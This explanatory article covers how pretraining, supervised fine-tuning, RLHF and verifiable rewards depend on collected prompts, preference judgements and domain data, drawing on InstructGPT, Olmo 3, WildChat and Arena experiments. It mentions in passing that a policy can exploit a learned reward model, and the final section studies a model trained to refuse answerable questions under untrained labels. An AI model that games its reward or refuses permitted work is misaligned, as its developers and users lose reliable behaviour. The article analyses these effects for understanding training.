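# Why fine-tuning and alignment of language models require collected prompts, human preferences and domain data

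## From predicting text to acting as an assistant

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with from a billion to more than a trillion adjustable numbers (its parameters), which developers train to continue text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers turn a model into an assistant through a second round of training, called fine-tuning. Alignment is the part of that work that aims to make the model act as its users and developers intend. Both require data that someone has to collect: prompts (the inputs a model has to respond to), human preference judgements between responses, and domain data, meaning examples, documents or marking criteria from one field such as medicine or programming. This data is needed because of what the first round of training optimises.

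### Pretraining and its objective

In that first stage, pretraining, developers gather a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the parameters so as to make this loss small:

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A token assigned a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The collections can grow so large because the text itself contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label anything. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The Chinese developer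 DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for the models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. This stage produces a base model.

The loss over a whole body of text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. Suppose that three in ten documents containing some question follow it with another question. A perfectly trained base model will then do the same three times in ten. More pretraining brings the model closer to the mix of everything people write after a question, including answers, further exam questions, multiple-choice options, jokes and confident falsehoods. The model's probabilities reflect how likely each continuation is, regardless of how useful it would be to the person asking.

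In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues presented InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts in French, including one about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. This was a reasonable prediction, because such a request could easily appear in a list of writing exercises. Given the same request, InstructGPT started a story about a lost and exhausted frog.

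Other examples in the paper are similar. When asked what the list C does in a short program, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that pumpkins are strong magnets. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

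Better prompts can partly replace fine-tuning, and GPT-3's users relied on them. They learned to describe a document whose natural continuation was the text they wanted. One sample prompt in the paper introduces a passage with the words "My second grader asked me what this passage means" and breaks off where the parent's plain-language version would start. To give the base model a fair chance, two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best text to put before every request, and the best prefix improved GPT-3's results considerably. Contractors still preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the prefixed GPT-3 in about 71% of comparisons, against about 85% without the prefix. So the base model already had part of the ability, and prompting brought out some of it. Fine-tuning brought out more, and users no longer needed to know about prefixes to benefit from it.

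### What the objective leaves open

Pretraining does not determine which situations the model will have to handle. The loss weights each kind of text by how much of it there is, and requests to an assistant make up little of what people have published. Collected prompts are therefore needed to supply the mix of requests in actual use (the prompt distribution). When OpenAI began the InstructGPT project, people rarely sent instruction-like prompts to GPT-3, so contractors had to write the first batch.

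Nearly every prompt also has many fluent, on-topic responses, and the statistics of text do not determine which one a person would prefer. That depends partly on taste, such as length or tone, and partly on policy. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. This may seem inconsistent, and the researchers admit that they were postponing some hard design decisions, but they could not have learned which to prioritize from any amount of web text. Training gets this information from preference judgements, in which an annotator states that one response to a prompt is better than another.

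A further gap is competence in particular fields. Pretraining text contains both good and bad examples of medicine, law and code, mostly unlabelled, and a general annotator often cannot tell them apart. OpenAI generally instructed its contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, a sensible rule that leaves less ordinary preference data for specialised work. Domain data fills this gap with worked examples from practitioners, specialist documents, test suites and marking criteria.

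### The stages of fine-tuning

InstructGPT made a three-step sequence standard. For the first two steps, OpenAI used the work of about 40 contractors, whom it hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI and chose partly by a screening test on sensitive material. The training sets were small, even for the time.

| Stage | Training prompts | Contractors wrote | Customers submitted | What people added to each prompt |
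|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

**Supervised fine-tuning.** Pairs of a prompt x and a response y go in, and a model that imitates such responses comes out. The loss is the pretraining loss again, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the response:

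L = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Only the data has changed, and the mathematics is the same as before. After a request, the next token is now always part of a response that a contractor thought good, so the model that best fits these examples answers requests.

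The figure of about 13,000 somewhat overstates the variety, because OpenAI asked contractors to write overarching instructions with sets of examples, then built several training items from one instruction by sampling different examples. Judged by the loss on held-out demonstrations, the model started to overfit after a single pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. The imitation loss did not track people's preferences here, which is a fair argument for measuring those preferences directly.

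**The reward model.** For each prompt in the second set, earlier versions of the model produced between four and nine responses, and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI used the prompts, responses and rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which assigns a single number to any response to a prompt. It is trained so that the difference between two responses' numbers predicts which one a contractor would prefer. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. A computer can then apply the contractors' judgement, including its errors, to millions of new responses without further human work.

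The third stage, **reinforcement learning**, needs prompts but no human labels. The training program draws a prompt, the policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. A KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model, restrains the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. Developers call the last two stages together reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can repeat these stages by collecting fresh comparisons of the improved policy's responses, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy.

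OpenAI also needed the original pretraining text in the third stage, reinforcement learning, alongside the prompts and preferences. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into this stage reversed most of the decline, though the model still lagged on some of the tests. Raising the KL penalty worked less well.

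### What InstructGPT showed

Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, the order from worst to best was GPT-3, GPT-3 with the hand-picked prefix, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after reinforcement learning, so each new kind of data improved the outputs further.

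The preference for InstructGPT held up well when the researchers checked two possible sources of bias. Most of the graders had also produced the training data, but contractors who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts came from people who were already using InstructGPT models, but rerunning the test on prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3 did not change the results significantly.

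The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was not better than GPT-3 in every respect. Ouyang and colleagues report that it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although the other InstructGPT models were generally more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the response should use only information from the input, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

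Fine-tuning took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model French or programming. More likely, it mostly changed which of the model's existing abilities show up in response to a request.

InstructGPT also often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs, although more than 96% of the training prompts were in English and very few concerned code. Fine-tuning therefore does not require an example of every case, but it does seem to require some that are near enough, and it is difficult to say beforehand what counts as near. For example, InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. When the researchers asked why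 it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced mystical nonsense, while InstructGPT wrote a long, polite paragraph about what some experts believe, without rejecting the premise. The researchers suspect that the training set held few prompts with false premises.

### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks nobody needs to be asked which response is better. A sum has an answer, and a program passes its tests or fails them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts a check of this kind where the reward model used to be. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, writes out the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximise

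E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is 1 if the response y to the prompt x passes the check and 0 if it does not, π₀ is a reference model, normally the one that training started from, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further in pursuit of the reward. A prompt and something to check against (a known answer, a test suite) go in, and a policy that passes the check more often comes out.

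*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that verifiable rewards are attractive because they remove a learned component that the policy could exploit. The same paper says that DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, developed long chains of reasoning and learned to check its own work through large-scale training on such rewards. By September 2026, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) described the method as the usual choice for bringing out reasoning ability. It also noted that the method had spread to tasks that are only partly checkable, where a model scores the response against a rubric, a list of written criteria.

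Developers who use this method still have to collect data, but they need prompts whose responses a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers did without a reward model because every prompt in their reinforcement-learning set has an unambiguous programmatic check. The prompts must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. GRPO, the algorithm that many of these systems use, samples several responses to one prompt and rates each against the rest of the group. If all of them fail or all of them pass, the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, devotes chapters to both the stalled start, when every reward is zero, and the collapse of the signal under pass-or-fail scoring.

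Verma also distinguishes the three methods by what they give a model, with supervised fine-tuning giving it form, preference tuning giving it taste, and verifiable rewards giving it judgement that a program can check. Domain data rightly has no separate place in this scheme, because all three methods use it. It supplies expert demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, expert comparisons for preference tuning, and tests and answer keys for verifiable rewards.

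### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Olmo 3 is the easiest current system to inspect, since the Allen Institute released the data and intermediate models for every stage. Its developers added a step called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this step, the model continues the prediction task on 100 billion tokens of selected material, which is heavy in code and mathematics and deliberately includes instructions with responses and written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining runs of equal length, one with the instruction and reasoning data and one without. Including this data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

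This blurs the old line between a base model and an assistant. A base model trained on many requests followed by responses will presumably handle a request for a frog story better than GPT-3 did in 2022, so GPT-3's failures may not represent base models today. But base models still reproduce patterns from their training text. In one experiment, the team left in the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The base model then constantly wrote these markers into its own output, which disrupted the software that extracts the answers, and its score on a set of school math problems fell from about 49 to 0. Replacing the markers with ordinary text restored most of the score.

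After midtraining and a short stage that teaches the model to handle long documents, the team applies supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse most of this recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. About 228,000 teach tool use, and 186,000 are Python programming problems.

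There are now about 165 times as many examples to imitate as InstructGPT had, and much of that material is the output of other models. The number of preference comparisons has not grown. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so OpenAI's 33,207 ranked prompts already yielded at least 199,000 comparisons, although pairs from the same ranking give the model much of the same information.

The Allen Institute also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without demonstrations or preference pairs. The training covered mathematics, code, precise instruction-following and a general mix, chiefly so that researchers could study how the pretraining data affects the outcome. The standard order of stages is a convention that works well, but developers can leave out parts of it. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days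 to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with 47 days for pretraining in the broad sense and nine for everything after. Those nine days include repeated runs of each stage with different settings, so they are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 2%, but fine-tuning is clearly no longer a negligible part of training.

Companies that build general assistants tend to use both kinds of reward. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a mixture of human-written and synthetic demonstrations, then reinforcement learning in which the type of prompt determines the type of reward. A reward model trained on a large volume of preference data scores responses to general text and image prompts, while a rule scores responses to mathematics and science prompts by comparing the answer with the known one. In Apple's human evaluations of multilingual use, the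 model after reinforcement learning beat the model after supervised fine-tuning by 16 wins to 9 losses, so adding preferences to demonstrations still brought a gain, as OpenAI had found it did in 2022.

DeepSeek's pipeline for its V4 models departs furthest from the 2022 pattern. The company first trains a set of specialist models, each on one domain, by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards from that domain. It then uses on-policy distillation, which replaces the previous generation's joint reinforcement-learning stage. In this step, a single model writes its own responses and learns from the probabilities that teacher models assign to them. The first half of the process is thus organised around domain data, which the InstructGPT paper hardly treats as a separate item.

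The treatment of preferences has changed as much. Rules and test cases are used for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company has dropped the conventional reward model and the extensive human annotation behind it. Instead, the model being trained scores responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says that this gives better results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". This is a developer's account of its own product, but even on that account, people's role has shifted to choosing the prompts, curating the rubrics and supplying the few annotations from which the judge generalises.

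## How collected prompts decide where behaviour is trained

Tests, rubrics and judge models now do some of the work that annotators did for InstructGPT, but every method described so far still starts from a set of prompts. The mix of prompts determines which behaviour fine-tuning improves, because each objective averages over them.

### The objective as an average

Let D(x) be the share of the training data that the prompt x makes up. Training then maximises a quantity of the form

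J(π) = Σₓ D(x) · G(x)

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over all possible prompts, and G(x) measures how well the policy does on the prompt x alone. What G measures depends on the method:

- In supervised fine-tuning, G(x) is the average of log π(y | x) over the responses y that the training data pairs with x.
- In reinforcement learning, G(x) is the average reward minus the KL penalty, as before, but for a single prompt: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)). Here π(· | x) stands for the policy's probabilities for all responses to x, and π₀ is the starting model.

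Training a reward model has the same form, except that the reward model replaces the policy and G(x) measures how well the reward model's scores predict the annotators' choices on x.

In practice D is a finite list. If it holds N prompts, each entry has a share of 1/N, so a prompt that occurs twice has a share of 2/N. OpenAI ran 256,000 rounds of reinforcement learning over InstructGPT's 31,144 prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times.

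Training moves the parameters in the direction in which J rises fastest, and that direction is a weighted sum with the same weights:

∇J = Σₓ D(x) · ∇G(x)

A prompt with D(x) = 0 adds nothing to either sum. If D contains no medical questions, the model's medical answers can get better or worse without changing J.

Training usually also changes a model's responses to prompts outside the training set, because the same parameters produce all of its responses. This side effect can be welcome, as it was for InstructGPT's handling of French and program code. The KL penalty gives less protection against unwelcome side effects than one might expect, since the training program computes it only on the training prompts. If those prompts include no medical questions, a policy could drift far from π₀ on such questions without increasing the penalty.

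*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives InstructGPT's full objective, which includes one term that trains the model on text outside the collected prompts. This term adds γ · E[ log π(z) ] to J, where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ is a weight. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and β to 0.02, and used eight pretraining passages for every round of reinforcement learning. The term preserves the model's general ability to predict text, but it contains no information about which answer to a medical question is good.

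If an idealised model could set its response to every prompt independently, the best policy would maximise each G(x) separately, and the exact value of D(x) would not matter as long as it was above zero. Real models share parameters across prompts and train for a limited time, so doing better on one kind of request can mean doing less well on another. The share of each kind of request in D then determines which trade-offs are worth making.

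### A worked example with coding and health

Suppose that 90% of the training prompts are about coding and 10% about health, while in actual use the figures are 60% and 40%. Suppose also that after training the average quality of the responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 for coding and 0.6 for health. The average score depends on the mix:

- On the training mix: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87
- In use: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

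A developer who tests the model on held-out prompts from the same collection will measure 0.87, while users get 0.78. Training also tends to make parameter changes that raise coding quality by 0.02 and lower health quality by 0.1, because they raise the training average by 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008. The same changes lower the average in use by 0.040 − 0.012 = 0.028.

Weighting the examples can correct the mix. The right weight for each kind is its share in use divided by its share in training, which is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for health and 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3 for coding, so each health example counts six times as much as each coding example. The weighted average is 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.6 = 0.78, which equals the score in use.

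Even with weighting, everything the model learns about health comes from the same 100 of the 1,000 prompts, and a condition that none of them mentions is no better represented than before. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each prompt, gives 500, so the weighted set is about as informative as 500 evenly weighted prompts. The developer also has to know the mix of prompts in use, which nobody knows for a new product.

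If a kind of request has no examples, the formula divides by zero, and no choice of weight can make up for the missing examples. The developer has to collect prompts of that kind or hope that training on other prompts carries over to it.

### Prompts that annotators write

Before InstructGPT had any users, OpenAI's contractors had to write its prompts themselves, and they wrote three types. For "plain" prompts, they made up any task they liked, while aiming for variety. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples. For "user-based" prompts, they wrote tasks based on the uses companies had listed when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A separate contractor first rewrote those applications as vague, high-level tasks to keep them anonymous.

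The prompts that contractors invented did not look much like those from customers. In the data for supervised fine-tuning, the contractors' prompts had a median length of 324 tokens, compared with 67 for the customers' prompts. The demonstrations written for the contractors' prompts were shorter, with a median of 18 tokens, compared with 39 for the customers' prompts. The worked examples in the few-shot prompts probably explain much of this difference. Still, training only on the contractors' prompts would have given the model many long inputs with very short answers, while customers mostly wanted longer answers to shorter prompts.

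### Prompts from logs of real use

Once the first InstructGPT models were running, OpenAI collected prompts from people who used them in the Playground, a web page where customers try out models by hand. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI displayed a notice that it might train future models on the prompts. It took no prompts from the finished products customers had built on its models, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

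That reason was respectable, but the choice excluded many people. Questions typed into a company's customer-service bot were not in the data, though a developer might happen to paste in a similar one. The Playground's users were also unrepresentative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and the resulting group leaned towards those employees' networks.

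OpenAI then cleaned the logs in several ways, each of which changed D:

- It filtered prompts containing personal information out of the training set.
- It removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt.
- It kept at most 200 prompts per user. (An appendix puts the limit at roughly 200 per organisation.)
- It assigned each user entirely to the training, validation or test set, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and testing.

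The cap on prompts per customer prevents heavy users from dominating the data. A customer at the cap supplied about 0.6% of the prompts for reinforcement learning. Without the cap, a customer who sent tens of thousands of requests could have supplied more prompts than all the others combined. The cap probably affected only a small minority, since the roughly 5,200 customers in that set contributed an average of about six prompts each.

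Large chatbot companies now have much larger logs, and they ask for consent differently. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied the privacy policies of six American developers. All six appear to train on users' chats by default, and some keep the chats indefinitely. Four appear to include children's chats. These findings are uncertain because the policies often leave out essential information about what the companies do. If the findings are right, these companies' prompts cover ordinary use far better than a research dataset can, because most users never made a choice about sharing their chats.

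### Public conversation datasets

Researchers outside these companies depend on released data. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public a free chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and published the conversations. Visitors needed no account, but had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm again before they could type. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the researchers collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. They used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced the internet addresses with coded versions.

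Automatic removal is imperfect. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), other researchers later alerted WildChat's creators to further information in the released conversations, and the creators took steps to remove it.

Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five earlier public datasets. The last column gives the share of user messages that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged as toxic. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is an estimate from a sample of 1,000 conversations.

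| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Conversations | Average user message (tokens) | Languages | Flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 52,002 | 20 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 15,011 | 110 | 1 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 46,283 | 33 | 11 | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | Users who shared their chats | 94,145 | 94 | 41 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Real chatbot users | 1,000,000 | 70 | 65 | 3.08% |
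| WildChat | Users of the free chatbot | 1,039,785 | 296 | 68 | 6.05% |

Experts and language models asked to produce useful prompts write almost no abusive or sexual ones, so a developer who trains only on Dolly or Alpaca has almost no toxic prompts to reweight. WildChat has many, though nearly nine in ten of its flagged messages are sexual. The amount also depends on which release a developer downloads. The standard version of WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger collection, leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations and keeps 3.2 million others, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

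Zhao and colleagues also tested how well the datasets cover one another. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-2 7B, on the opening prompts of one dataset and measured how well it predicted the opening prompts of the others. If one dataset includes most of what occurs in another, a model trained on the first should predict the second's prompts well. The model trained on WildChat predicted the Open Assistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any model except those trained on these datasets themselves. WildChat therefore seems to contain most of what the older collections contain, as well as material they lack.

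WildChat's prompts may not match what most people ask. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, about 62% of the English ones were classed as assistance and creative writing, and under 7% were about coding. *Trust No Bot* (2024), which examines what people disclose to chatbots, points out that WildChat's collection method may attract sensitive or disallowed requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that free use without a login may have drawn people with lower incomes or people in countries that ban ChatGPT, though nobody can check this because the users are anonymous.

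Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 with the part of WildChat-4.8M that dates from before September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations during the period, and from 32% to 17% in WildChat. Requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12% in Copilot and from 23% to 55% in WildChat. WildChat's users as a whole resembled Copilot's most active ones, and many of the later WildChat conversations were templates that a program had evidently sent in bulk. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat "does not represent typical user–AI interactions".

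They are right about the difference, but Copilot is a doubtful standard for "typical". It is an assistant attached to a search engine, the sample covers only its English-language interface, and a language model assigned the categories in both datasets. WildChat's mix might suit a developer building a writing assistant better than Copilot's. The comparison does show that two large records of real use can differ by a factor of two or more on how common a basic kind of request is, and that the mix can shift noticeably within six months. Either problem is enough to make a reweighting scheme wrong.

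Researchers can also collect conversations that users have made public through shared links. *ShareChat* (2025) did this for five chatbot platforms, removing personal details with the same software as WildChat and using a language model to audit the result. Choosing to make a conversation public is a weaker form of consent than agreeing twice to a research release. People also presumably share the conversations that amused or impressed them, so dull requests, which are the majority, will be underrepresented.

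### What counts as a duplicate

How much deduplication removes depends on how duplicates are defined. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* deleted exact copies from WildChat-4.8M, which shrank the collection by about 10%, from 3.2 to 2.87 million conversations. It then removed overlap with the older WildChat release and everything not in English, which left 1,016,665. A filter for repeated runs of seven words cut these by three quarters, to 247,830. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) removed near-copies from the original WildChat, which reduced it from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000.

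Each duplicate kept in the data increases that prompt's share of D. If ten thousand people ask how to word a resignation letter, the repetition reflects real demand, and removing the duplicates makes the training mix less representative of use. But keeping ten thousand copies of a translation template sent by one script would train the model for that script. These cases can't be distinguished by filtering on text alone. Counting distinct users would help, which is another reason to record who sent each prompt, but such records are hard to reconcile with promises of anonymity.

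### GPT-3 trained on academic tasks

OpenAI directly tested how much the choice of prompts matters. Before InstructGPT, researchers had built large instruction datasets by adding plain-language instructions to existing academic tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review or answering questions about a passage. Two of these datasets were FLAN, with 1.2 million examples, and T0, with 96 million. OpenAI sampled about a million examples from T0 to make the comparison fair.

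OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each collection, trying more than one training setup. It then used InstructGPT's reward model to score saved versions of each model on customers' prompts, and picked the version with the highest score. Both selected versions had trained on 896,000 examples. FLAN's score had levelled off after about 400,000, so more data of the same sort would probably not have helped. Selecting versions this way gave the academic models a small advantage, because it favoured those that did best on the kind of prompt OpenAI would test them on.

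Contractors preferred InstructGPT to FLAN in 78% of comparisons and to T0 in 79% (both ±4 points). FLAN and T0 did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a good prefix added to the request.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives two reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, and those are a small part of what customers wanted. Contractors sorted the customers' prompts by use:

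| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18% of actual use, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. The academic collections therefore put most of the training objective's weight on tasks that account for less than a fifth of use. The other reason is that a collection of academic datasets can't easily cover the variety of inputs that real users come up with.

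InstructGPT also had preference data and reinforcement learning, which the academic models lacked, so the 78% and 79% overstate the effect of prompts. A fairer comparison is with the OpenAI model that had only supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with that model and the T0 model 26.8%. The supervised model trained on about one seventieth as many prompts as the academic models, though it went through them 16 times.

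Contractors had written nearly nine in ten of the winning dataset's prompts, so its advantage cannot have come from using real logs. More likely, it won because the contractors asked for the sort of thing customers ask for, and because the demonstrations were written as help for a person. An academic classification task often has a one-word answer, and a model trained on many of these may learn to give curt answers. The experiment changed prompts and responses together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

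The test prompts also came from InstructGPT's own customers. The ranking might well have been different on academic tasks, since reinforcement learning on customer prompts had made InstructGPT worse at several of them. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

### Varying the share of Arena data

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a widely watched ranking, and companies whose models take part also receive prompts from the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI and Google have each received around a fifth of all Arena data. It also tests how much a developer could gain by training on this data, using an experiment that changed the training mix in steps.

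Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere three times with the same settings, for 1,300 steps of 128 examples each. They varied only the share of examples from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own fine-tuning data, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. They then gave each model 500 English prompts from ArenaHard, a test set of difficult Arena prompts, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare its responses with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

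| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The total amount of training stayed the same, so the win rate more than doubled only because the mix changed. Raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 30% added 19 points to the win rate, and raising it from 30% to 70% added 7. We would expect roughly this from the average over prompts, because going from no examples of a kind to some matters more than going from many to more. Singh and colleagues did not tune the mix and regard the gains as a lower bound.

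MMLU scores did not improve, and in fact dropped slightly. They take this as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena, which is plausible, but MMLU is weak evidence for it. The test mainly measures knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, so a different fine-tuning mix was unlikely to raise the score. The drop also does not grow with the share of Arena data. A test on open-ended requests from a different group of users would have been stronger evidence.

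Arena's prompts are unusual. The site limits them to 12,000 characters, and developers are overrepresented among its users. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025. Some of the improvement on ArenaHard could therefore come from training on near-copies of the test questions.

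The experiment has two further weaknesses. GPT-4o was the judge, and although ArenaHard results closely track the human ranking on Arena, a model judge can favour certain lengths and formatting. The Arena examples also differed from Cohere's data in their responses as well as their prompts, so the trained models may have learned a style that does well on Arena, in addition to practising on Arena's questions. Separating the two effects would require having a single model write all the responses in both pools, so that only the prompts varied. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers about unequal treatment. The result should ideally be repeated elsewhere for that reason, though a jump from 23.5% to 42.7% on 500 prompts is far too large to be chance.

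## What goes wrong when prompts are few or untypical

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at requests missing from its training prompts, and testing it on those prompts will not reveal the damage. An experiment from July 2026 shows how complete the damage can be.

### Training on three task types out of six

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren from the ARC-Easy dataset and put one of six labels, from "Distribution: A" to "Distribution: F", in front of each. The questions were of the same kind under every label, so a model that can answer them under one label can answer them under all six.

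The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small Google model with a billion parameters 20 patterns of behaviour, which they call conditional policies. Each policy answers questions under three of the six labels and refuses under the other three, which gives 20 possible combinations. The responses in the 13,506 training examples named the policy, so the researchers could always see which one was active. After this stage, the model picked a policy more or less at random and followed it.

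Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to 4,800 questions under labels A, D and F, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E. By the end, the model almost always used the policy that answers only under A, D and F.

A short calculation shows why. Let wᵢ be the probability that the model uses policy i, and rᵢ the average reward of that policy on the training prompts. The model's average reward is R = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ. Barzdukas and colleagues treat each wᵢ as e^ηᵢ / Σⱼ e^ηⱼ, where training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ. The slope is then

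∂R/∂ηᵢ = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

so training strengthens every policy that does better than the current average. Suppose that the policies are always right when they answer. The ADF policy earns 1, nine policies that share two labels with it earn 2/3, nine that share one label earn 1/3, and the BCE policy earns 0. With equal weights the average starts at 1/2, and the policies that earn 2/3 gain along with ADF. Once the average passes 2/3 they lose ground too, and only ADF is left. Behaviour under B, C and E appears nowhere in the calculation.

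The model retained its ability to answer. In a simpler version with two labels and two policies, training on one label raised accuracy under that label from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, but lowered accuracy under the other label from 40% to zero. Training on the other label reversed the result. The same pattern appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different question sets.

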